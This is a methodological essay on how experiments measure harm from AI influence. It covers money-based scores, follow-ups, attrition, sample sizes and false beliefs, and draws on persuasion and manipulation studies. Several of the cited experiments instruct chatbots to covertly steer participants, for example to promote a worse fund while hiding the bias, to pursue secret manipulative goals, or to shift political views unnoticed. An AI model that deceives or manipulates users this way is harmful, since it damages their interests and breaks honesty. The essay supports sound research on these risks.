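# Harms that monetary measures miss in studies of AI influence

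## What monetary measures record and why experiments use them

Studies of AI influence test whether talking to an AI system changes what people believe or do. Typically, researchers recruit volunteers online, have some of them talk to a chatbot that favours one option, and compare their choices with those of volunteers who had no such conversation. Many of these studies measure the result in money, such as a bonus that participants lose, a sum they give away or stake, or a cash offer they turn down.

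Suppose a woman taking part in an experiment from home has to set up a savings plan and choose between two funds. She asks an AI adviser which is better, and the adviser has been instructed to favour the worse one. It makes a short, friendly case, she follows its advice, and the researchers pay her about six pence less than the other fund would have earned her. The score accurately measures the money she lost, but it leaves out the quarter of an hour she spent, any mistaken idea about fund fees that she applies to her real pension, and whatever her sister does on her recommendation. It also doesn't show how the adviser persuaded her, or whether she would mind if she knew.

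Influence is the broadest term in this field and covers any effect the system has on a person's beliefs or behaviour. Persuasion, in the narrow sense, is influence by reasons and evidence that the person can weigh. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or subverts reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) counts manipulation as one kind of persuasion, while *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats the two as opposites. Akbulut and colleagues also separate process harm, the subversion of someone's reasoning whatever the result, from outcome harm, a change in belief or behaviour that damages the person's interests. Monetary measures can record only outcomes, so they cannot distinguish an adviser who deceives the woman with the savings plan from one who is honestly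 mistaken, since she loses six pence either way.

The control condition is the comparison group, which gets no AI influence or a neutral version of the interaction. Without it, researchers couldn't tell how much of her loss the adviser caused, since many people pick the worse fund unaided. A payment is incentive-compatible if participants do best for themselves by choosing what they really prefer or reporting what they really believe. A flat fee for turning up gives them no reason to do either, so the payment has to vary with what happens in the experiment. Cox and Sadiraj call this property salience in *Incentives*.

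### Losing money, committing it and refusing it

The phrase "monetary outcome" covers three different quantities, and only one of them is a loss by construction.

A payoff loss is how much less money a participant ends up with than similar participants in the control condition. The savings plan is one example. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Overmark and colleagues, 2026) describes another. The researchers gave each target of persuasion a set of values under which one policy was best, and paid the target a $1 bonus for every round in which she chose it. The persuader was either another participant or OpenAI's o3 model. A target who was talked out of the best policy did not get the dollar. She was clearly worse off in money, because the researchers had fixed beforehand which policy earned the bonus.

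A monetary commitment is a payment or stake that researchers take as a sign that influence worked. Akbulut and colleagues let participants donate a bonus, stake it on an investment plan or trade it for a trial of a food supplement. Such a payment doesn't by itself show whether anyone is worse off, which can be hard to judge when the money goes to charity. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a real lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would donate to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none, differences small enough to be due to chance.

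If a larger study confirmed these results, the AI would have left its users with £4.60 more of the prize, on average, at the expense of a malaria charity. A researcher who scores donations as losses would have to call this adviser beneficial. One who scores the missing donations as the harm would be counting harm to people who never took part. From the amount given, a researcher can tell that something shifted a decision, but not who, if anyone, the shift hurt.

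The remaining quantity is cash that a participant refuses in order to keep an item. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), for example, offered people $1 in place of the e-book they had just picked. Someone who turns down the offer has a dollar less than she could have had, but she has shown that she preferred the book at that moment. Counting the dollar as harm would require a separate reason to think her valuation was mistaken.

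### Why researchers pay

The custom comes from experimental economics. Gneezy (2026), in *Experimental methods*, traces it to Vernon Smith, who argued in 1976 that the values people adopt when they merely role-play are "weak, erratic, and easily dominated by transactions costs". Smith proposed attaching cash to the outcomes, so that the researcher knows what participants are trying to get more of. Economists call this induced-value theory. Payoff losses depend on this step. In the policy experiment, for example, the target had a best option only because someone had attached a dollar to it.

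Real stakes also discourage careless answers. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, reports evidence from older reviews. In one, hypothetical stakes shifted the typical answer in 26 of 36 studies. In another, covering 31 studies, answers were nearly always closer to the theoretical prediction when the money was real. Raising the hypothetical sums does not seem to remove the difference. Drobner, Goerg and Kopsacheilis (2026), in *Real incentives really matter*, found that people put in much less effort for hypothetical bonuses than for real ones, even when the hypothetical amounts were radically increased.

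Fitzgerald adds that when an experiment tests a treatment, researchers need to check whether real stakes change the treatment's effect. Knowing whether stakes change the average answer does not settle this. The check requires a design that varies both the treatment and the stakes, and Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran three experiments of that kind. They asked participants about small visual details in films, choosing questions that their AI tool nearly always got wrong, and let them decline to answer. In the paid versions, a correct answer earned ten cents, a wrong one cost ten cents, and declining cost nothing.

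The most useful of the three for this purpose had 843 participants and reminded those in the paid groups of the stakes before every question. Participants with access to the AI consulted it on average 5.27 times out of six when unpaid and 4.53 times when paid, and their share of correct answers was 11% unpaid and 16% paid. Participants without the AI scored 28% unpaid and 27% paid, so payment did not improve their accuracy. Access to bad advice therefore lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points in the unpaid groups and 11 in the paid ones, and an unpaid study would have overstated the harm by about half. Payment did not eliminate the problem, however. Even with ten cents at stake on each answer, participants with access to the AI declined to answer only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without it.

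Small payments do not always make behaviour more consistent or improve performance. In the dictator game, where one person decides how to split a sum with another, *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026) reports that real stakes of £1 made answers more scattered than hypothetical stakes did. With hypothetical stakes, answers clustered around an even split. A repeat with £5 gave the same pattern. Gneezy cites a review in which payment improved performance in only about half the studies, and an experiment with IQ questions in which people who received a small payment did worse than people who received none. The case for real stakes seems good when a task has a right answer and carelessness is the main worry, but weaker for decisions about generosity, where participants have motives of their own. A payment rule that is incentive-compatible in theory may also fail in practice. Danz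 and colleagues reviewed tests of such rules and concluded that the most popular ones for eliciting beliefs discourage truthful answers.

Money also has the advantage of being a common unit. A pound lost through a bad fund is the same size as a pound lost through an overpriced subscription, whereas four points on one study's trust scale have no fixed relation to four points on another's. This advantage holds only within one type of measure, because a pound of lost payoff and a pound donated measure different things.

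Finally, a payment does not depend on what participants say about themselves, which can differ greatly from what they do. The people whom Maier and colleagues paired with an AI rated it about nine-tenths of a standard deviation above the human advisers for both trustworthiness and how convincing its advice was, but their donations were no different. They also tended to rate an adviser as less manipulative the more it agreed with them, so a flattering adviser would have scored well on a questionnaire about manipulation. These results do not show that the ratings were meaningless. When advisers named an amount, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90, so participants had little reason to donate different amounts. Greater trust in the AI might still matter if its advice were worse.

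In exchange for these advantages, researchers can study only a narrower range of decisions. The stakes stay small because researchers cannot ethically cause anyone serious financial loss, and many decisions cannot be priced. Sabour and colleagues instead gave 233 participants hypothetical dilemmas, some about purchases and some about personal troubles, with a neutral AI agent as the control condition. In the personal dilemmas, participants who talked to a manipulative agent switched to a harmful way of coping, such as self-blame, in 42.3% of cases, compared with 12.8% with the neutral agent. A bonus scheme would not have detected that difference. However, because the dilemmas were hypothetical, participants had nothing to lose by answering without much thought.

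### The dominated-fund experiment

The savings plan described at the start comes from *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) and is the best demonstration so far of what a payoff loss can establish. Each investor received 100 units of experimental currency in each of six periods, with 400 units worth £1. The investor first chose a fixed amount, between 15 and 100 units, to put into an index fund every period. The rest stayed in an account that paid no interest. In each period, the index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and otherwise fell by 10%.

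Two providers offered a fund on this index. Provider A took 2 units from every purchase and 9% of the final value, while Provider B took 6 units and 3%. Both funds track the same index, so its movements multiply both investments equally and only the fees determine which fund is better. Ignoring index movements, an investor who puts in x units each period keeps (x − 2) × 0.91 with A and (x − 6) × 0.97 with B. Someone who invests 40 units keeps 34.58 with A and 32.98 with B. Someone who invests 100 keeps 89.18 with A and 91.18 with B. The two amounts are equal at about 66.7 units, so A is better for anyone who invests up to 66 and B for anyone who invests 67 or more.

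The worse fund ranks below the better one in every possible market outcome, so economists call it dominated. This matters for measuring harm because in most investment studies, a participant who follows bad advice into a risky fund can defend the choice by saying she likes risk, but here no attitude to risk makes the worse fund a sensible way to earn more.

The final sample had 3,700 people. Of these, 300 invested without advice, and three groups of 600 invested with help from a chatbot, from the same chatbot presented as their bank's, or from another participant acting as adviser. The others played the advisers and the bank, or took part in a smaller comparison with financial professionals. A random draw decided which provider each adviser would promote. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, with instructions to steer undecided investors subtly and never to reveal its commitment to the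 provider it promoted. When the researchers asked the model for the better provider without any such instructions, it answered correctly 99% of the time. Investors received a fixed £2.50 plus whatever their plan had earned.

| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutral presentation | 87.2% | 34.4% |
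| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human lay adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The neutrally presented chatbot raised that share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and cut it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. It also misled competent investors. Among those who had put 67 units or more into the fund, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but 48.4% did so after the chatbot had argued for the wrong provider.

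The size of the measured harm depends on the control condition. The bank's chatbot, which promoted the worse fund, was 29.3 points worse than no advice and 52.8 points worse than the same chatbot giving good advice, but only 13.6 points worse than a human adviser who stood to earn a commission from the worse fund. All three comparisons are correct, and which one is relevant depends on what the AI would realistically replace.

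Self-reports would have revealed much less of this. Investors rated their satisfaction with the neutral chatbot's advice at 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. The difference is statistically significant, but investors who received advice against their own interest were still satisfied with it on the whole.

The experiment's weak point is measuring the size of the harm. Greubel and colleagues report the share of people who chose each fund, not how much money they lost. Their fees and payment rule imply that the worse fund cost an investor at most about nine pence in expectation, and many investors less. Averaged over everyone who heard the bad advice, the loss is under three pence. The experiment leaves little doubt that the chatbot made people worse off, but it could not show how much worse off a similar chatbot would make people outside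 the laboratory, where, as Greubel and colleagues point out, small differences in annual fees compound over thirty years or more.

### An accounting frame

A simple piece of bookkeeping helps to locate what a figure like nine pence leaves out. Let h stand for a setback to one of a person's interests, and index it by the person (i), the time (t) and the kind of interest (k). Total harm is then

H = Σᵢ Σₜ Σₖ [hᵢₜₖ(AI) − hᵢₜₖ(control)]

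The formula adds up how much worse things are with the AI influence than in the control condition, for every person, at every time and for every kind of interest. It is meant for finding omissions. Using it does not require assuming that pence, minutes and false beliefs can really be added up, and someone who thinks they cannot may read it as a list of places to look.

A monetary measure records only how much money the participant gains or loses during the session. It leaves out effects on the participant's other interests, effects after the session and effects on other people, and so counts them as zero. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits in their own experiments, which involved no real-world harm and only partly address manipulation of groups or whole societies.

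Researchers need to subtract the control group's results when measuring lost time and mistaken beliefs, just as they do with money. If the woman with the savings plan spent fifteen minutes on the study, only the minutes beyond what an unadvised investor spent can be attributed to the adviser. If she leaves with a wrong idea about fund fees, the adviser may not have caused it, since more than a third of unadvised investors also chose the worse fund, and some of them presumably already held the same idea. Researchers who want to include these harms therefore have to measure time and beliefs in the control condition as well.

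Even just recording each person's gains and losses separately can change the result. In the version with the bank's chatbot, another participant played the bank and received £2.50 whenever the investor took the promoted fund. An investor who followed the bad advice could expect to lose about nine pence at most. The combined total for both people therefore shows an expected profit of more than £2.40 from the deception, which came out of the research budget.

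## Harm that comes later or is spread over many people

The researchers could record the bank's gain and the investor's loss separately only because both people took part in the study and were paid. An adviser can also do harm after a study ends or to people outside it, as when the woman with the savings plan misjudges her real pension or her sister copies her.

Delayed harm appears only after a study's last measurement. Diffuse harm is small for each person but large in total, or it falls on people outside the study. One piece of bad advice can cause both, but detecting them requires different changes to the study. Whether harm counts as delayed depends on the study's length. A loss that appears after three weeks is delayed harm in a one-day experiment but an ordinary result in a two-month one. A longer study would not reveal an overcharge of ten cents per customer, which happens in full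 on the first day but is too small to distinguish from chance. Researchers need more participants to detect it, and they need to include people outside the original group to detect harm to them.

### A gap that grows for thirty years

Retirement saving is a clear example of delayed financial harm. Someone who invests £10,000 for 30 years at 5% a year ends up with about £43,200. If an adviser steers her to a fund that charges half a percentage point more, she earns 4.5% and ends up with about £37,500. The gap between the two funds is only £50 after one year, but it grows to about £760 after ten years, £2,420 after twenty and £5,770 after thirty. Discounted to today's value at 5% a year, the final gap is about £1,330, nearly 27 times what a one-year study would record.

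Researchers can sometimes reproduce a delayed loss in one laboratory session. If they know the rule that links today's choice to the later loss, as they do with fees and interest, they can simulate thirty years in a few minutes and pay participants the result. The six-period savings plan that Greubel and colleagues designed comes close, but it doesn't reproduce the way annual fees compound, because each provider took its percentage fee only once, at the end. An investor who put in 40 units each time therefore ended up about 4.6% worse off with the dominated fund, and the percentage would have been the same after sixty periods. Researchers could test compounding fees by changing the payment rule so that a provider takes a share *a* of the fund in every period. The investor would then keep (1 − *a*)ᵀ of the fund's value after T periods, and the percentage gap between a cheap fund and an expensive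 one would widen each time.

Outside the laboratory, the rule is seldom complete. A real saver may notice the fees after two years and switch, or lose her job and stop paying in. Investors in the experiment chose once for all six periods, so this kind of compressed payoff measures the loss to someone who never looks at the plan again. Other harms have no rule for calculating their later effects. Nobody knows how quickly a mistaken idea about fees spreads into a person's other decisions, or how much a friendship suffers from a month of neglect. To find out, researchers have to question the same people again later.

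### Designing a follow-up

A follow-up measures the same participants again days, weeks or months after the interaction. It should cover what people have done as well as how they feel. After bad advice about funds, for example, researchers could ask participants whether they have since bought a fund, what it charges and what they would tell a friend about fees.

Researchers can also offer the original decision again, with real money. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Some had just talked to an AI that argued for donating, some to a professional fundraiser, and some to an AI about an unrelated topic. Compared with the unrelated conversation, the fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later,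 the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice, and could no longer detect an effect of either persuader. The follow-up found no sign that the AI had made participants habitual donors, so the extra 21 pence from the first day may be close to the full cost to them.

Follow-ups should be timed to suit the harm. Someone may regret a purchase within days, but a habit of confiding in a chatbot may take a year to affect their friendships. Several follow-ups are better than one because they show how an effect changes over time. In *Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a chatbot used four kinds of argument to make the case for legal markets in kidneys, and participants gave their views again after one, seven and eighteen weeks. Most of the changes remained after one week. After seven weeks, only the arguments that told a story still had a detectable effect,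 although the four kinds combined had one even at eighteen weeks. A single follow-up after a week would have missed most of the fading.

Follow-ups need to include the control group, because people change for reasons unrelated to AI. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a trial of a single chatbot session designed to change how people thought about a recent breakup. After a month, distress had fallen by 9.84 points in the chatbot group and 7.26 points in the control group, so about three-quarters of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. If a chatbot instead left its users two points worse off than the control group, they would still feel much better than at the start, and the chatbot would look like a success in a study without a control group.

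The result also depends on what the control group does in the meantime. *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being* describes a trial in which the control group was on a waiting list. The chatbots strengthened people's intention to look after their mental health with digital tools, but after a month it had returned to its starting level. In the waiting-list group, the same intention dropped by about half a point within ten days and stayed down, apparently because the wait discouraged people. The chatbot users therefore ended about half a point ahead of the control group, despite no lasting gain over their own starting point. An active control, which gives the comparison group a similar task without the influence, reduces this problem. Sheen, for instance, had the control group write a short paragraph about their own views on kidney markets.

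### A trial of personal advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran one of the most informative follow-up studies so far. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people from a representative UK sample. Most of them spent 20 minutes talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships. The researchers varied the model's instructions and whether it could see personal details about the user, creating eight versions of the adviser. The control group talked to GPT-4o about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked everyone how they were and whether they had followed any advice.

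Of the people who discussed a personal problem, 75.6% reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who received tips on their hobbies. Discussing a problem therefore added about 16 percentage points, and quoting 75.6% alone would greatly overstate the effect. People did not become noticeably more cautious as the stakes rose. More than 60% still reported following advice that an automated rating classed as high-stakes because it was consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming.

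On the day of the conversation, the researchers could have measured only intentions. If the advice had been bad, most of the damage would have come in the following weeks as people acted on it, and a payment at the end of the session would have reflected none of it. Follow-up can reveal such harm, although this trial was unlikely to produce much because its software checked every message and replaced the harmful ones before participants saw them. A later review found that 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful, and that 22 participants would have seen at least one without the filter. The trial also relied on what people said they had done, and some may have misremembered or wanted to please the researchers. If both groups exaggerated equally, the comparison still holds.

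Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower on a combined measure of well-being than the control group (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15). By the same follow-up, the gap was 0.02 points and indistinguishable from zero. Anyone who measured well-being only on the first day would have concluded that personal advice from AI makes people feel worse. Part of the early gap seems to have come from the control group, since talking about hobbies cheered people up for a while.

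An average can conceal a few people who are badly affected, so Luettgau and colleagues also looked for individual deterioration. By the follow-up, about 6–8% of participants in each condition had moved into the clinical range for depression or anxiety, or had become reliably worse. The rates were much the same among those who had only discussed hobbies. Without this control group, the deterioration would have looked like an effect of AI advice. However, the check is less sensitive than the size of the trial suggests. If the nine conditions were similar in size, the control group had around 250 people, and a rise from 7% to 10% could easily be due to chance. The trial also tested one short conversation in the general population, so it is a poor guide to the effects of months of heavy use by someone in distress.

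### How long changed attitudes last

Most of the evidence on how long AI influence lasts comes from studies of political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked 76,977 UK adults to discuss political issues with models that tried to persuade them. A month after the first of their three experiments, they contacted participants again, and 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

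Before the 2024 US presidential election, David Rand and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Harris voters moved almost four points out of 100 towards Trump after about six minutes with the pro-Trump chatbot, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris after talking to the pro-Harris one. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on this research, reports that roughly a third of the shift remained after a month.

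Effects faded more slowly in two other experiments. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot that argued for giving undocumented immigrants access to lower college fees. Compared with a video on an unrelated subject, the chatbot moved attitudes by 0.363 points on a five-point scale immediately and by 0.206 points after five weeks. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared a chatbot that praised social media with one that gave a balanced view. The difference in attitudes was 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later.

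The 2026 study with the charity donations had the longest of these follow-ups. It also included policy debates, where the AI's effect fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 over five to ten months. The effect of the human persuaders, who included champion debaters, fell from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4.

| Study | Subject | Time to follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | Social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
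| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | UK political issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| *AI chatbots can persuade voters* | US presidential candidates | 1 month | About a third |
| Chen and colleagues | Immigration | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | UK policies | 5–10 months | 14% |

Effects seem to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If an effect shrank by 60% every month, only about 1% would remain after five months, far less than the 14% that remained in the longest study. The comparison is rough because the models and subjects differed, but it's a good reason not to extrapolate from a single follow-up.

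Persuasion can do lasting harm even if its effect on attitudes fades. If a chatbot persuades someone two days before an election, she votes while the effect is near its peak, and changing her mind later does not change the result. The same is true of signing a contract or leaving a job. Researchers therefore need to know both how long the influence lasted and what people decided during that time.

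### When participants do not come back

Attrition is the loss of participants between one measurement and the next. It makes results less precise, and it distorts them if the people who leave differ from those who stay. People harmed by a chatbot may be too unwell or too angry to answer another survey. In the advice trial, about 95% of participants returned, so attrition could have had only a small effect on the results. Longer studies usually lose a much larger share of their participants.

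Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with AI characters, including fictional heroes and romantic partners. About a year later, 439 of them (37%) completed a second survey. Both surveys asked about users' well-being, how intensively they used the chatbots, how much they used them for companionship, and how much they disclosed about themselves. The second also asked how much time they spent with other people in person.

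People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later. Those who used them more heavily in the second survey reported lower well-being, even after adjusting for their well-being in the first. They also spent less time with other people, which accounted for part of the link. The associations are small. Someone one standard deviation above average in intensity of use spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with other people, and the part of the link between chatbot use and lower well-being that runs through this reduced time is about 0.02 standard deviations.

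This pattern is consistent with companion chatbots displacing friends, but it doesn't establish that they do. Everyone in the study had chosen to use Character.AI, so there was no randomised control group. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they couldn't tell whether using the chatbots had reduced that time or whether people who lacked company had turned to the chatbots. A randomised trial of relationship-seeking AI avoids this problem, but it lasted only four weeks.

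How far could the missing participants change such a result? Suppose 40% of participants return, and 20% of those report harm. The people known to be harmed are 8% of the original group. If nobody among the missing 60% was harmed, the true share is 8%, and if all of them were, it is 68%. In general, if a share *r* return and a share *p* of those are harmed, the true share lies between

*rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*).

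The width of this range equals the share of people missing, so a study ten times as large would have a range just as wide if the same share of people returned.

If 95% returned, the same 20% would give a range from 19% to 24%. In the advice trial, the difference in following advice would still be about 10 percentage points, down from 16, even if every missing person in the advice groups ignored the advice and every missing person in the control group followed it. The opposite assumption would raise the difference to about 20 points. In a trial where only 40% of each group returned, such worst-case assumptions could turn a large apparent harm into a large benefit.

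The worst case is usually unlikely. Most of the people Zhang and colleagues lost had stopped using Prolific, the website used to recruit them, which is weaker evidence of harm than refusing to talk about a chatbot. About 60% of the original participants were no longer active there and could not be contacted. Of the 480 or so who remained, more than 90% answered.

Even so, heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return for the second survey. Each additional standard deviation of intensity in the first survey lowered the odds of returning by about 37%, and each additional standard deviation of well-being lowered them by about 27%. The second survey therefore underrepresented the heaviest users, who would be the most likely to suffer if heavy use is harmful.

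Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for this with the Heckman correction, which uses each person's answers to the first survey to estimate her chance of returning. It then adds a term to the model of well-being that is larger for people who returned despite a low estimated chance. This term removes some of the bias if unmeasured reasons for returning also affect well-being. The method works best with a variable that influences who returns but doesn't affect well-being. The number of tasks a participant had previously completed on Prolific is a plausible candidate, and it was the strongest predictor of return. The researchers acknowledge that no such correction can recover what the missing people would have said.

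Researchers measuring how far an effect has faded should compare the same people at both times. Otherwise a change in who answers can look like a change in what people think. Sheen's sample, for example, shrank from 632 people to 499, then 449 and finally 350. Hackenburg and colleagues addressed this in 2026 by recalculating the immediate effect for only the conversations they could follow up. Checking that equal shares of each group return helps but isn't enough, because the treatment group might lose people who were upset while the control group loses people who were bored. Paying people more to return may also help. Zhang and colleagues paid $4 for the first survey and $10 for the second.

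### Losses too small to detect

Now consider a chatbot that costs each user an average of ten cents, perhaps by favouring slightly dearer products. Over 100 million users, the loss comes to $10 million. To see whether an experiment could detect it, suppose that what people spend varies for all sorts of other reasons, with a standard deviation of $5. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each of two groups is

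n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation and δ is the average loss. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a loss that is really there. With σ = 5 and δ = 0.10, n is about 39,200, so the experiment needs roughly 40,000 people in each group. Because δ is squared, a loss of five cents would need four times as many.

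With 600 people per group, which is large for this field, an experiment could reliably detect only losses of about 80 cents or more per person. Even if it found no difference, the 95% interval would still allow a loss of up to 57 cents per person, or $57 million over 100 million users. A finding of "no significant loss" is therefore weak reassurance about a widely used product. It would be more informative to report the largest loss the data allow, multiplied by the number of people exposed.

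If participants' earlier spending predicts three-quarters of the variation in their later spending, adjusting for it reduces the required sample to about 10,000 people per group. Companies that run popular chatbots could also randomly assign 80,000 users to groups at little cost, which few academic researchers can do.

Political influence presents the same difficulty, and Velez and colleagues tested it under fairly realistic conditions. They built their own chatbot service and paid 3,160 people to use it regularly. For eight weeks, one group's version argued against the user's existing opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. When the researchers treated one survey question as a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the shift was about one percentage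 point, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7. Detecting a one-point shift reliably with the same design would take around 37,000 people, more than 14 times as many as completed the final survey.

A shift of one percentage point may not harm anyone, but it could decide an election. If a company uses its chatbot to push ten million voters in the same direction, a shift of that size amounts to 100,000 votes. Velez and colleagues make a similar point about close elections, although they consider the danger smaller than many people fear.

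Their experiment also shows that multiplying laboratory results by the number of users can be misleading. A third group used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, of the kind used in most persuasion studies. That conversation moved the hypothetical vote by 21 percentage points. Applying that figure to every chatbot user would overstate the covert campaign's effect about twentyfold, because the subject seldom came up in ordinary use. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten of its users never saw it mentioned. Estimates of financial losses need the same care. If an experiment finds that bad advice about funds costs nine pence, the total loss depends on how many people ask a chatbot about funds, which is far fewer than use chatbots at all.

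Weekly surveys over the eight weeks showed no clear sign that small effects accumulated. But participants had so few conversations about basic income that this is weak evidence about influence people encounter every day.

An average loss can hide how the harm is distributed. An average of ten cents per user may mean that everyone pays ten cents too much, or that one user in a thousand loses $100 and the rest lose nothing. The second case is much worse for those who lose $100 if they have little money. A group of 600 users would more likely than not include no one who lost that much. For rare and serious losses, researchers may learn more from complaints or bank records than from a larger experiment.

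### Harm to people outside the study

Adding participants to a study makes its estimate of harm to them more precise, but adds no information about anyone else. If the woman's sister loses £1,000 by copying her, that loss is not counted in either the treatment or the control group, however many participants the study has.

Leaving out such harm can even reverse the sign of a result, as with the malaria donations. For example, an AI that writes a more convincing insurance claim leaves its user better off at someone else's expense.

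Companion chatbots may cause this kind of harm to the people around their users. Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone gives time and attention to a chatbot instead of a partner or friend, the partner or friend also loses company and support. They suggest that if this became common, it could weaken the trust and mutual help that communities depend on. This is reasonable but untested, since they surveyed only users. Flattering advice raises a similar concern. If a chatbot assures a man that he was right in a quarrel with his wife, he may be less willing to apologise to her.

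Studies that compare advised users with a control group miss harms that reach both groups. Suppose chatbots send so many savers to one fund provider that it can raise its fees for everyone. Customers in the control group also pay the higher fees, so the increase cancels out when researchers subtract the control group's losses from the advised group's. The same problem arises with collective traps, in which people use a product mainly because others do.

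Researchers can recruit some outsiders. They could survey the partners of people who use companion chatbots, or ask participants in a study of financial advice whom they told about it and then contact those people. To study effects that spread through a workplace or a town, researchers can choose at random which workplaces or towns get the chatbot, and measure everyone in both groups. These designs need many more people because colleagues tend to resemble one another, so each additional one adds less information. With workplaces of 50 people and a correlation of 0.05 between colleagues, the sample has to be 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45 times as large. Detecting the ten-cent loss would then take about 138,000 people in each group instead of 40,000.

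## False or distorted beliefs that cost nothing during the study

A false belief usually costs a person no money until they act on it, and most experiments end before anyone does. If the adviser gave the woman with the savings plan a mistaken idea about pension charges, it did not reduce her bonus.

### When a changed belief is a harm

Researchers usually measure beliefs by asking people, before and after a conversation with an AI, how strongly they agree with a statement or how likely they think it is to be true. The difference between the two answers shows how much someone's belief changed, but not whether they ended up worse informed.

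A belief is false if the claim is untrue. A person is overconfident if she is surer of a claim than her evidence warrants, even if the claim is true. Suppose an adviser recommends the better fund in such a friendly tone that she becomes 99% certain it is better. She is right, but she would have been just as certain if the adviser had been lying. Researchers can't detect overconfidence from one answer, so they have to look at many. If someone is 90% sure of each of a hundred claims and only sixty are true, she is overconfident. A belief can also change without becoming false or overconfident, as when someone comes to believe that police should use live facial recognition. Informed people disagree about that, and her new opinion may be as good as her old one or better.

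Some studies record how much people's beliefs change but not in which direction. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some versions the model had a hidden goal, which could be harmful, such as getting users to share more personal data, or benign, such as protecting their privacy. Participants rated statements like "Companies generally act in users' best interests", and the main outcome was how far each rating moved in either direction. Someone the AI talked out of naively trusting companies therefore counts the same as someone it talked into trusting them, if their ratings moved equally far. This is a reasonable way to study how easily people's beliefs change, but it can't measure harm.

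Even when a belief is false, philosophers disagree about why that is bad for the person who holds it. Some think it is bad only because of its effects, such as poor decisions, needless worry or quarrels. The harm of a false belief is then the loss it can be expected to cause. Paying half a percentage point too much in fees on a £10,000 pension for thirty years costs about £1,330 in today's money. If a mistaken idea about fees gives the woman a one-in-ten chance of making that choice, her expected loss is £133, roughly 1,500 times the nine pence that the experiment put at risk.

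On the other view, being wrong about something that matters to you is bad in itself. Suppose a chatbot convinces a man that his late brother once cheated him. He does nothing about it and hardly feels upset. If the story is false, many people would still say that believing it is bad for him, because he cared what his brother was really like. An opponent can answer that false beliefs nearly always have effects, so people's reactions to an imaginary case with no effects are unreliable. The view also needs some restriction, since being wrong about a trivial fact, such as the number of lamp posts in a city, doesn't seem to make anyone worse off.

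Both views give researchers a reason to measure beliefs, so they can do so without settling this dispute. The dispute does affect which beliefs they should worry about. If only effects matter, a false belief about the Moon landings barely harms its holder, while one about the dose of a medicine could kill her. Neither view covers the complaint, based on autonomy, that manipulation wrongs people even when it leaves them with true beliefs.

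### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues measured beliefs and payments in the same people. They ran nine studies for Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, personal finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that argued mainly for one side. The rest had a conversation of at least five exchanges with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to favour one side. For half of these people, the model was told to use specific manipulative tactics. For the other half, it was given a covert goal but told not to deceive anyone or invent information. Participants then gave their view again and received two requests, one free and one that cost money.

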